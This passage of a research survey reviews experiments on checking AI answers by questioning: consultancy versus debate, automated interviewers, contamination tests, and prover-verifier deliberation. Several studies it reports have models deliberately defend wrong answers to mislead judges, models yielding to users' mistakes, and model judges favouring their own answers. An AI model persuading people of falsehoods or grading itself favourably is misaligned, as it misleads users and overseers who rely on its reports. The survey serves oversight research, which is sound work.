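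Michael and colleagues expect consultancy to become less reliable as models get better at arguing, because skilled human consultants misled judges more often than GPT-4 did. They also read the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and found that in 52% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent would have a strong incentive to quote that evidence.

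### Evidence that questions fail to bring out

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a more persuasive AI adviser. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second step selected the one most likely to convince a judge. Each session lasted three rounds. In the main test, 21 trained judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions about QuALITY stories.

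The judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. People who saw neither the story nor any arguments were wrong about 40% of the time, though on a different set of questions, so consultancy again seems to have been much better than no help.

Khan and colleagues read every session that ended in a wrong verdict. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge did not get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but often did not get it.

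Suppose the question is why a character left home, and the consultant quotes two lines suggesting that she was afraid. The judge asks whether any passage suggests another reason. An honest consultant would say no if there were none, but a dishonest one would say no even if there were, so the judge learns nothing from that reply. Without access to the story, the judge can't search for such a passage and can only ask again.

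Khan and colleagues also tested whether it matters who asks the questions. In some consultancies the human judge questioned the consultant, and in others GPT-4 Turbo asked the questions and the human read the finished transcript. The judges' accuracy did not differ significantly. Judges of debates were also equally accurate whether or not they asked questions. This surprised the team, because questions let judges direct the debate towards whatever they were unsure about.

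Longer questioning may still help. When language models judged consultancies, their accuracy rose as the number of rounds increased to six. Both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive, but accuracy improved because the dishonest ones' persuasiveness fell more. However, selecting more persuasive arguments helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

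### No gain from questioning Claude Opus 4.5

The newest study is also the least encouraging for follow-up tests. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgments from five experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects, including nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each question offered two statements, for example that the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale machine in 2022, and that it was only the first public petascale machine, a thousand times slower.

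Participants chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then went through three rounds of consultancy or debate and answered again. Claude had instructions to persuade the judge and never concede. The table gives the results as numbers of people.

| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41 (51.25%) | 38 (41.3%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
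| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Right after | 39 (48.75%) | 53 (57.6%) |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57, then 73 | 58, then 68 |

Consultancy changed the minds of 34 of 80 people, but slightly more of them moved away from the truth than towards it. One would expect this if Claude argued equally well for right and wrong answers. Participants still became much more confident.

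The evidence for debate is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. The debate group started well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Its final score was only nine points higher, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The better evidence is that far more people in the debate group moved towards the truth than away from it. Accuracy also rose after debate in the other three experiments, although none of the gains was statistically significant. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no subject specialists checked them.

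The debate participants read finished transcripts. The consultancy participants seem to have typed their own questions, since they used a chat platform and Carro and colleagues describe the judge as posing questions, but the paper doesn't say so explicitly. If they did, the two groups differed in how many advisers they had and in whether they asked questions or only read. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that asking questions instead of reading makes little difference, so the second adviser more likely explains the debate group's gain. Either way, being able to ask questions did not protect people from a persuasive adviser.

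Questioning probably helped in the story experiments and not in this one because the story judges had verified quotations, while Carro and colleagues' participants had only Claude's word and were told not to look anything up. Among Khan and colleagues' judges, 13 of the 16 who answered a survey said they relied on the quotations most. When the team removed the quotations in a test with a model as judge, accuracy fell because advisers defending wrong answers could lie more easily.

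Other explanations are possible. Claude Opus 4.5 is a much newer model than GPT-4 Turbo and may argue better. Khan and colleagues also trained their judges and kept the best of them, whereas Carro and colleagues recruited theirs online for a single session. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

Carro and colleagues also used weaker AI models as judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after consultancy. Several of these models already answered most questions correctly on their own, so an adviser had less room to improve their accuracy than people's.

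### Whether assigned answers make the test unfair

The main objection to consultancy is that an ordinary chatbot isn't told to defend a wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and describe consultancy as a worst case. They worry that training a model on human approval can teach it to sound truthful when people can't tell the difference, so a chatbot may come to mislead people without being told to.

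The objection has two parts. One is that a good chatbot is wrong far less than half the time. This is easy to correct for, because researchers can apply the rates at which judges accept right and wrong answers to a model of any accuracy, as long as those rates stay the same.

The other complaint is harder to answer, because an ordinary chatbot may defend its mistakes differently. A consultant is told to convince the questioner, but a chatbot that has made an honest mistake may correct it when asked to work through the problem again, or may volunteer evidence against its answer. If so, consultancy exaggerates how often people still accept wrong answers after questioning.

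It could also make wrong answers look easier to catch than they are. GPT-4 defended the wrong answers it was assigned so badly that judges rejected 87% of them. When a chatbot is sincerely mistaken, its explanation may be consistent, as it was for the engineer who accepted a count of eight stereoisomers. Michael and colleagues' judges also knew that the consultant was as likely to be wrong as right, and most people who consult a chatbot are less suspicious.

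One way to avoid the problem is open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its own answer and then defends it. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, wrote about the idea in 2024, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used it as a baseline. In that study, a stronger model solved programming problems and visual logic puzzles, then defended its solutions to a weaker model, which could see the whole problem and judged whether each solution was correct.

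Hearing only a defence of an answer still made judges more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. On the logic puzzles, for example, explanations led judges to accept more correct solutions but also more incorrect ones. Adding a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairings, with little change in how often judges rejected right ones.

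In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser that defended its own solution did not significantly improve on a single adviser in one pairing and made results worse in another.

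Elasky and colleagues answer part of the objection, because their advisers made sincere mistakes and still misled the judges by defending them. But the judges were models and asked no questions, so the results may not apply to a person who can ask whatever they want. The team left questions out partly because asking questions had shown no significant effect on accuracy in early trials.

Bowman and colleagues' experiment is the closest to ordinary use because it had human questioners and an assistant with no assigned answer. It found a clear benefit, but participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew too little to doubt them. The assistant also agreed with some of the participants' misunderstandings, much as the models in the previous section gave way to mistaken users.

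### How confidence relates to accuracy

Questioning an adviser makes people more confident, and their confidence can rise faster than their accuracy. On the exam questions, Bowman and colleagues' participants were 54% confident and 57% accurate when working alone, compared with 80% confident and 75% accurate when using the model. The researchers also combined the participants' answers into a single vote, weighted by confidence. When that vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the reading questions.

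Michael and colleagues scored judges in a way that rewarded accurate probabilities, heavily penalised confident mistakes, and deducted points for extra rounds. A judge who stayed at 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Judges who questioned human consultants chose the right answer 74% of the time but averaged −1.24. Much of the shortfall came from the deduction for extra rounds, but even without it, their confident mistakes would have cancelled out what they gained by being right. Debate judges averaged a better score, −0.89.

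Within one kind of session, more confident verdicts still tend to be right more often. In Khan and colleagues' debates without questions from the judge, about two-thirds of verdicts were given with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, 61% of all verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 75% among people who were at least 85% confident. But the same level of confidence can go with quite different accuracy in different settings. After consultancy with Claude, people averaged 73% confidence and were right less than half the time.

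### What a satisfied non-expert's verdict is worth

The acceptance rates from these experiments show roughly how strongly a non-expert's approval suggests that an answer is right. Each row of the table takes its likelihood ratio from one kind of consultancy. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is an estimate that assumes Claude defended right and wrong answers equally often. In that case, an overall accuracy of 49% means that people accepted both at nearly the same rate.

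| Acceptance rates taken from | Likelihood ratio | If 50% of answers are right | If 70% are right | If 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no verified quotations | About 1 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Human consultants, verified quotations | 2.2 | 69% | 84% | 95% |
| GPT-4, verified quotations | 5.7 | 85% | 93% | 98% |

The last three columns show the chance that an accepted answer is right. With human consultants' rates, approval roughly halves the risk of error for a model that is right 90% of the time. With the rates from Claude, an accepted answer is no more likely to be right than the model's first answer.

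Rejections become less reliable as the model improves. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and a non-expert accepts 88% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They reject 108 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so nearly two-thirds of the rejected answers were right. Their verdicts are correct 852 times, compared with 900 if they had accepted everything. Someone who knew that the model was usually right would probably reject fewer answers, but would then also accept more of the 100 wrong ones.

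## Automated interviewers that score a model over several turns

Experiments with human questioners are slow and expensive, so several research teams have had another model ask the questions. *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of one round of questioning at about 7 cents with its automated interviewer and $2.44 with a person. A model can also follow the same instructions for hundreds of questions, and researchers can fix its settings so that another team can rerun the test.

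The third reason is contamination, which happens when a benchmark's questions and answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering the answers. If the interviewer writes new questions during the test, the model can't have memorised them.

Most of these interviewers have a reference solution and produce a score. It is harder for a questioner to accept or reject an answer without knowing whether it is right.

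### From a benchmark question to a report

Kim and colleagues' interview has five steps:

1. The interviewer rewrites a benchmark question. In MATH, a set of competition problems, it replaces numbers with unknowns or leaves out a detail. In DepthQA, a set of science and engineering questions, it writes a new question that the same reference solution answers.
2. The model answers, and the interviewer grades the reply against the reference solution.
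3. If the reply contains an error, the interviewer gives feedback without revealing the answer, and the model tries again.
4. The interviewer asks a follow-up question. In MATH, it asks a model that was right to justify its reasoning, and asks a model that was wrong about whatever it seems to have misunderstood. In DepthQA, it asks about a fact that the answer left out.
5. The interviewer writes a report with scores, typical errors and a summary of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

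One DepthQA interview shows how a follow-up can test whether a model knows something its answer left out, without giving it away. The initial question was why the roots of unity, the numbers that give 1 when raised to a certain power, matter in mathematics and physics. The model listed fields that use them but, unlike the reference solution, didn't explain how to find them. The interviewer then asked for the sixth roots of unity and their angles in radians. This question doesn't explain the method, but a model that knows it can place six points evenly around a circle, at 0, π/3, 2π/3, π, 4π/3 and 5π/3.

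Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o as the interviewer to test six models, all now obsolete, on 500 MATH problems. The table shows the percentage each model solved.

| Model | Original question | Rewritten question, first answer | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 44.4 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 45.4 | 30.3 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8 | 25.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
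| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2 | 12.8 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.2 | 8.2 | 23.6 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 14.0 | 8.8 | 22.2 | 34.8 |

DepthQA scored each model by the share of its factual claims that were correct. Two rounds of feedback raised the score from 91.6% on the first answer to 98.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 98.7% to 99.9% for GPT-4o.

### What a score after feedback measures

The MATH scores could only rise, because the interviewer gave feedback only on wrong answers. In the experiments where models' answers were challenged, by contrast, models often gave up correct ones. The interviewer also had the solution when it gave feedback, so the later scores measure how well a model uses hints, not what it can do unaided.

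On MATH, even the first answer is hard to interpret, because rewriting can remove information that the model needs. A model can still solve one rewritten problem, which says that a two-pound cake requires *y* cups of flour and asks how many cups two five-pound cakes need (5*y*). But another problem asks for the product of three whole numbers that depend on the values 104, 468, 144 and 2006, and the interviewer replaced all four values with letters. Llama 3.1 70B first guessed that each whole number was 1. By the time it succeeded, it was using the original values, presumably supplied by the interviewer. Some of the improvement after feedback may therefore come from restoring information that the rewrite removed.

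Rewriting the questions can't explain all of the improvement. Kim and colleagues also used 316 reasoning problems from a benchmark called MINT without rewriting them, and two rounds of feedback raised GPT-4o's score from 75.3% to 85.8% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 46.7% to 71.7%.

Feedback can also change which model scores higher. Qwen2.5-Math beat Llama 3.1 70B by five points on first answers to the rewritten MATH problems but trailed it by seven after two rounds of feedback. Someone choosing a model to work unsupervised would care about the first-answer scores, while a tutor who plans to correct the model's work might care more about the scores after feedback.

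Extra turns did not always make the scores more repeatable. Kim and colleagues ran each interview five times and measured the standard deviation, or how far scores typically fell from their average. Between the first and fifth attempts within an interview, the standard deviation fell from 2.4 to 0.8 percentage points in DepthQA, where scores were close to the maximum and had little room to vary. It rose from 3.6 to 7.0 points in MATH, and from 5.3 to 13.3 on the harder MATH problems. Those harder problems are the better guide to expert-level questions, and a single interview gives an unreliable score on them.

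### Separating knowledge from memory

*KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tests through conversation whether a model understands the answers it gives on a benchmark. An interviewer starts from a benchmark question and the model's answer, then asks up to five rounds of questions about the knowledge involved. A separate evaluator rates each reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness. Earlier replies count more, with the first of five counting about 2.2 times as much as the last. The evaluator can end the conversation if a reply is empty, off topic or invented.

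Separating the interviewer from the evaluator lets other evaluators rescore the same conversation. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 for both roles and compared its scores with the average ratings of three human experts on 100 samples. The correlation was 0.81, versus 0.52 for MT-Bench, an earlier automated method.

They then trained a small Llama 2 model on the answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its benchmark score rose, but it did worse in conversation than a similar model that had not seen the answers. Kim and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with their rewritten questions. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran another in *JUDGEAGENT*, whose system generates new questions on related topics. Each table cell gives the score without training on the test, then the score with it.

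| Experiment | Benchmark | Model | Original questions | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | ARC-Challenge | Llama 2 7B | 52.8, then 76.8 | 66.3, then 51.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | MATH | OLMoE | 8, then 69 | 5, then 12 |
| Shi and colleagues | MultiHop-RAG (news) | Llama 3 8B | 48.8, then 88.5 | 28.3, then 29.6 |
| Shi and colleagues | MedQA (medical exams) | Llama 3 8B | 62.2, then 82.5 | 69.9, then 65.6 |

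In all four cases, the interview removed most or all of the advantage from having seen the test. A small advantage remained for OLMoE, which scored 12% on rewritten MATH problems, compared with an average of 5% for versions that had not seen the test.

A model can do well on a benchmark and badly in conversation without having memorised the benchmark. The Llama 2 model that had seen the answers also gave less relevant and less coherent responses, so the extra training may have damaged its ability to hold a conversation. Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, slightly beat GPT-3.5 across five benchmarks but scored 74 in conversation to GPT-3.5's 92. Yu and colleagues suspected contamination, but a model with good knowledge and poor conversational skills could produce the same results.

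KIEval is also hard to use on models stronger than the interviewer. Yu and colleagues first test the evaluator on the benchmark and keep only the questions it answers correctly. This makes the scores more trustworthy but excludes questions that a stronger model might answer and the evaluator can't.

### Adjusting the difficulty and topic

A model's score on a test that is far too hard for it doesn't show what it knows, so Shi and colleagues' system, JudgeAgent, chooses the difficulty of each new question from the model's results so far. A correct answer earns 1 point for an easy question, 1.5 for a medium one and 2 for a hard one. Questions without a difficulty label count as medium. The next question is easy if the average score is 0.5 or less, medium if it is above 0.5 and up to 1, and hard if it is above 1.

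Suppose a model gets two of three unlabelled questions right. Its average is 3/3 = 1, so the next question is medium. If it answers that one correctly, the average rises to 4.5/4 = 1.125, and the question after that is hard.

JudgeAgent chooses topics using a map of terms that occur together in the benchmark's reference texts. In one medical interview, it moved from a question about closed abdominal injuries to questions about injuries of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. The model being tested, GLM4-Flash, kept getting these wrong. JudgeAgent wrote advice about this gap, and the model then answered the original question correctly.

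Shi and colleagues treat such improvements as evidence that the interview has found real gaps. On MedQA, the advice raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 85.0% to 92.4% and GLM4-Flash's from 80.1% to 92.8%. But advice from an interviewer that has seen the model's mistakes and the answer key may simply be a good hint. When Shi and colleagues skipped the interview and based the advice only on the original questions, GPT-4.1 still gained 4.9 of the 7.5 points and GLM4-Flash 6.4 of 12.7. The interview mattered more for Qwen3, which gained only 1.3 of 4.7 points without it.

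Another of their experiments suggests that the advice contains more than clues to individual answers. When they gave the models advice written for other questions on related topics, GPT-4.1 still gained 5.6 points, compared with 6.9 from advice written for the same questions. But the related questions shared medical terms, so advice about one could still point towards the answer to another.

### Comparing an explanation with other answers

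*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated interviewer that looks for contradictions without an answer key. It splits a question and the model's explanation into short statements, looks for links between them and turns those links into yes-or-no questions. For each question, it also predicts the reply that would be consistent with the explanation.

An example comes from BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias. At a charity dinner, a Jewish guest is donating items for an auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers. The question is who is giving. The model explains that the Jewish guest is giving items and the Sikh guest is giving information, then chooses the Sikh guest.

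Cross-Examiner generates several follow-ups, including one on whether the Jewish guest's donation implies giving items. The expected reply is yes, which fits the model's explanation. Another follow-up is "Is donating items giving?", and the expected reply is no, which fits the model's final choice. The expected replies conflict because the model's explanation already conflicts with its choice. If the model sensibly replies yes to both, the system records the second reply as an inconsistency. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that Cross-Examiner can't detect a mismatch between an explanation and the answer it is meant to support, although a person reading both could.

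The test of question quality used 20 explanations from one older model, Flan-UL2. The best version of Cross-Examiner made 40 attempts and failed to produce a question or an expected reply in 12 of them. At least two of three annotators gave 18 of the other 28 questions the top rating, which required a question that could expose a contradiction and a correct expected reply. When a language model wrote the follow-ups by itself, it failed in 4 of 60 attempts, but only 23 of its 56 questions got the top rating. Many of the rest were proper yes-or-no questions that could not have exposed a contradiction.

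### Consistent answers can be wrong

A model that applies the same mistaken rule every time, such as the one that gave the engineer eight stereoisomers, can answer every follow-up consistently, so Cross-Examiner would find no contradiction.

Other automated methods have the same weakness. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that all four types of error-detection method it tested struggled to detect errors that a model made every time. Detection improved when the researchers added signals from inside a second model, but people using an ordinary chatbot can't see those signals.

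An answer can also be right when the explanation is inconsistent. In one of Kim and colleagues' interviews, Llama 3.1 70B had to find three positive whole numbers from the equations *ab* = 52, *ac* = 234 and *bc* = 72. It divided the second equation by the first and wrote *c*/*b* = 9/4, although 234/52 is 9/2. It then derived *b*² = 32 and concluded that *b* = 4, although 4² is 16. Its final values were *a* = 13, *b* = 4 and *c* = 18, which satisfy all three equations. Someone who rejected the answer because of the faulty steps would have been wrong, and could have found this out by multiplying the numbers.

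Kim and colleagues' results also give a rough idea of how much a correct reply to a follow-up reveals about the final answer. On the MINT problems, GPT-4o answered follow-ups correctly 96% of the time when its final answer was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. About 86% of its final answers were right, so a correct reply raises the chance that the answer is right to 88%, while an incorrect reply lowers it to 57%. Across the six models, the likelihood ratio for a correct reply ranged from 1.0 to 1.6. These figures are only a guide, because the interviewer already knew whether the answer was right when it wrote the follow-up.

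### Mistakes by the interviewer

In the interview about the three whole numbers, GPT-4o did not point out either of the model's mistakes. It objected instead that the model had multiplied *b* by 2 without a clear reason, but the published conversation contains no such step. The model agreed that its explanation was inconsistent, then repeated both mistakes.

Kim and colleagues checked hundreds of the interviewers' contributions by hand and judged 90% of GPT-4o's rewritten questions, 86% of its feedback and 94% of its follow-ups acceptable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 73%, 58% and 62%. GPT-4o sometimes criticised a correct step, repeated the same feedback, asked about trivial details or treated the reference solution as the only valid method. A model can lose marks or need more turns because of the interviewer's mistakes.

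Feedback that revealed the answer also counted as unacceptable, but the 86% doesn't separate such leaks from other faults. Automated checks may help find these leaks. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) studies AI systems that interview people for qualitative research and uses a model to rate how leading their questions are. The model's ratings agreed with the experts' about as well as the experts agreed with one another (0.70 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on unclear questions was similar (0.60 and 0.62). Leading questions may be harder to spot in a knowledge test, because a rater might need to know the answer to see that a question gives it away.

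An interviewer that also grades the replies may favour answers like its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked the same answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was nearly three places. Showing the models' names reduced the average difference by only 0.09 places, so hiding names does little to prevent this bias. In simulated consultations with patients, the models favoured their own conversations by 0.5 to 0.6 places, whether they saw two turns or eight.

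Other studies have found little or no favouritism. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), three models scored 200 replies from long conversations, and none significantly favoured its own family. Kim and colleagues found signs of favouritism in only one of three interviewers, Llama 3.1 70B, and the effect was too small to change the rankings.

The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. In Ansari and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.2 places higher. A judge can score all answers strictly and still favor its own, which a comparison of scores alone would miss.

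The evidence is also mixed on whether questioning a model over several turns weakens the link between length and score. When Kim and colleagues' interviewer graded single DepthQA answers, longer ones tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.37 that weakened as the interview went on. Ansari and colleagues found a stronger link in their multi-turn task. Doubling the length went with a rise of 1.3 places in the rankings for single answers and nearly 3 places for consultations of four or more turns. It is unclear how much of this advantage was deserved, because longer consultations may have been more thorough and they had not yet finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgments.

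## Automated questioners that accept or reject an answer

*Trust but Verify*, by Sedoc and colleagues, describes an automated follow-up test called Prover-Verifier Deliberation. One model, the prover, answers an expert-level question, and a second model, the verifier, asks about the answer until it accepts or rejects it. Neither model has the answer key, unlike most of the interviewers in the previous section. The researchers use the key afterwards to check whether the accepted answers were right more often than the others.

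### How Prover-Verifier Deliberation works

1. The prover picks one of the options in a multiple-choice question. It supports its choice with a one-sentence statement, three to five separate sub-claims and a short explanation.
2. The verifier reads this material, but not the prover's private reasoning. It accepts the answer if the argument seems sound, and rejects it if it finds a clear flaw.
3. Otherwise, the verifier picks the weakest sub-claim and asks the prover to justify it. Sedoc and colleagues call this a challenge, although it gives the prover more to work with than "Are you sure?"
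4. The prover defends the sub-claim and may change its answer. The verifier then decides again.
5. If the verifier has neither accepted nor rejected the answer after 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

The system selects an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it, because a change suggests that the prover was unsure.

In one published conversation, the question was how to design a kit that quickly detects a retrovirus, a virus whose genes are made of RNA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the prover, chose the option of copying the RNA into DNA, sequencing the copy and building a test from it. One of its sub-claims was that RNA must be copied into DNA before sequencing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model acting as the verifier, objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. Sonnet replied that such machines exist but are not the standard, validated method for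 diagnostic kits. Haiku accepted the answer, which was correct.

Haiku's objection was right, because the sub-claim was false as Sonnet first stated it. Sonnet then weakened the claim but kept its answer, so the answer still counted as accepted without revision. Haiku could check the reply about standard practice only against its own training. Because Haiku carries out no prescribed checks, the theorems of Zhang and colleagues give no guarantee here.

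A stricter variant requires the verifier to challenge an answer at least once before accepting it. Its prompt describes the questions as harder than PhD qualifying exams and instructs the verifier to challenge by default and accept only if it is highly confident that the reasoning is airtight.

### Accuracy and the share of answers accepted

Prover-Verifier Deliberation is a form of selective prediction, in which a system gives its answers to some questions and withholds the rest. The accuracy of the accepted answers means little without the share of questions they cover, because a verifier that accepted only the single safest answer would probably be 100% accurate but almost useless. The accuracy of the withheld answers also matters, because it shows whether the verifier separated right answers from wrong ones or just accepted fewer of both.

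The table combines results from *Trust but Verify* and Zhang and colleagues for 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The likelihood ratios are for first answers that the verifier accepted unchanged.

| Question set | Prover | Verifier | Share accepted | Accepted answers right | Other answers right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
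| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 93.5% | 51.1% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% | Not available |
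| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | 2.0 |

On GPQA Diamond, the accepted answers of the GPT and Gemini pairs were almost equally accurate, but the two verifiers were not equally useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 187 of the 198 questions before selection. Its verifier withheld 86 answers, 78 of which were right, and reduced the number of wrong answers from 11 to 3. This may be worthwhile if a person or a stronger model reviews the withheld answers, as Sedoc and colleagues intend, but they did not test this second stage. The likelihood ratio of 1.5 is also very uncertain, because the prover started with only eight wrong answers.

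A second Gemini run used GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier, which accepted 75% of the answers. Again, 97.3% of the accepted answers were right, while the accuracy of the rest fell to 80%. Sedoc and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger verifier, which kept asking questions for much longer. But this run also allowed up to six attempts per question, which may also have contributed. The run used about 29 model calls per question, compared with about four for the original pair.

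Extra attempts also reduce accuracy. In the series of runs that gave the 93.5% figure, allowing retries raised the share of answers accepted from 55% to 80%, but the accuracy of the accepted answers fell to 88.6%. This is expected, because retrying is a milder version of asking until satisfied.

*Trust but Verify* also reports two different results for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond without explaining the difference. The main results give 84.2% accuracy with 77% of answers accepted, while the appendix gives the figures in the table. Chance can't plausibly account for a gap of more than 20 points in the share accepted, so the runs probably differed in some way. The stricter variant, which requires a challenge, had no consistent benefit across the two sets of results. In the main results, it raised accuracy from 84.2% to 89.9% and lowered the share accepted from 77% to 65%. In the appendix,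 it lowered both figures slightly, to 91.1% and 51%.

### Comparison with asking the same question eight times

A much simpler way to select answers is to ask the prover the same question several times in fresh conversations and accept an answer only if all the replies agree. Sedoc and colleagues did this with eight replies from Sonnet 4.6 and compared this method with the stricter variant from their main results.

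| How the answers were selected | Answers accepted, out of 198 | Wrong answers among them | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight identical replies | 142 | 12 | 8 |
| Stricter verifier | 129 | 13 | About 6 |
| Both | 107 | 4 | About 14 |

Repeated sampling accepted more answers and let through fewer errors, so the only advantage of questioning the prover here was that it used somewhat less compute. The standard verifier uses even less, needing only about three calls.

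But the two methods caught different mistakes. The verifier withheld 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which all eight replies agreed, and repeated sampling flagged 9 of the verifier's 13 errors. Accepting only answers that passed both tests left four errors among 107 answers. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that sampling measures whether the model gives an answer consistently, while questioning measures whether it can defend that answer. A model that always makes the same mistake would pass the sampling test but might fail under questioning.

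Agreement among the model's answers indicated correctness much more reliably here than in Ding's study of the same question set. Sonnet 4.6 got more than 80% of these questions right, so most of the answers it repeated were bound to be right. Unanimous answers are weaker evidence of correctness when a model is often wrong.

Two other baselines accepted almost every answer. When three copies of Sonnet saw one another's answers and revised their own, they agreed on 95% of questions and were right on 85.7% of those. When a single copy criticised and refined its own answers, 93% stayed the same, and 82.6% of those were right. The few answers that changed were right about as often, so an unchanged answer was not much more reliable than any other.

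Whether the verifier is a separate model also matters. Sedoc and colleagues had Sonnet write both sides of the conversation in a single reply, and Sonnet accepted every answer until they required at least one challenge. With that rule, 84% of the accepted answers were right, but so were 70% of the answers it did not accept.

### Harder questions

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet's answers were right less often when Haiku accepted them than when it didn't. Haiku accepted 134 of Sonnet's 417 wrong first answers and 24 of its 96 right ones. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious, because the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 13.9 points worse to 0.1 points better. Haiku's acceptance may have been uninformative rather than misleading.

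The pairing of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with a likelihood ratio of 2, but four in ten of the answers it accepted were wrong. The benefit was largest in subjects such as mathematics, where 77% of accepted answers were right, compared with 28% of the others. In engineering, accepted answers were right less often than the rest (31% against 56%), though there were only 25 questions.

*Trust but Verify* reports a small advantage for accepted answers for Opus and Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for this pair because the surviving records do not show whether the prover changed its answers. That row of the table therefore deserves less weight than the others.

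Spotting the failure on Humanity's Last Exam requires an answer key, although Sedoc and colleagues describe the failure as a warning sign that works without one. Comparing accepted with withheld answers requires knowing which were right. Someone using Haiku to check Sonnet on new questions would see only that Haiku accepted about a third of the answers, which a careful verifier might also do.

### Wrong answers defended on purpose

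Zhang and colleagues also tested a prover that was deliberately defending wrong answers. They gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to pick a plausible wrong option and argue for it. In a second version, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku 4.5 was the verifier in both versions and was not told about the deception.

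| Instructions to the prover | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for a wrong option | 12 of 198 (6.1%) | 186 of 198 (93.9%) |
| Argue for it, knowing that the verifier is smaller | 18 of 198 (9.1%) | 180 of 198 (90.9%) |

The difference between the two versions could easily be due to chance. Four of the rejections happened because the prover didn't reply in the required format, but leaving them out would barely change the rates.

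Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often than deliberate ones. In the ordinary GPQA Diamond run, it accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers, or 15%. With so few honest mistakes, this difference might also be chance, but there is a good reason to expect it. The deliberately wrong answers covered all 198 questions, including easy ones that Haiku could probably answer correctly. The honest mistakes came from questions that were hard for Sonnet, and many of those were probably also hard for Haiku, a smaller model from the same company. A stress test with assigned wrong answers can therefore make a verifier look safer than it is in ordinary use.

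### Why a verifier can share the prover's errors

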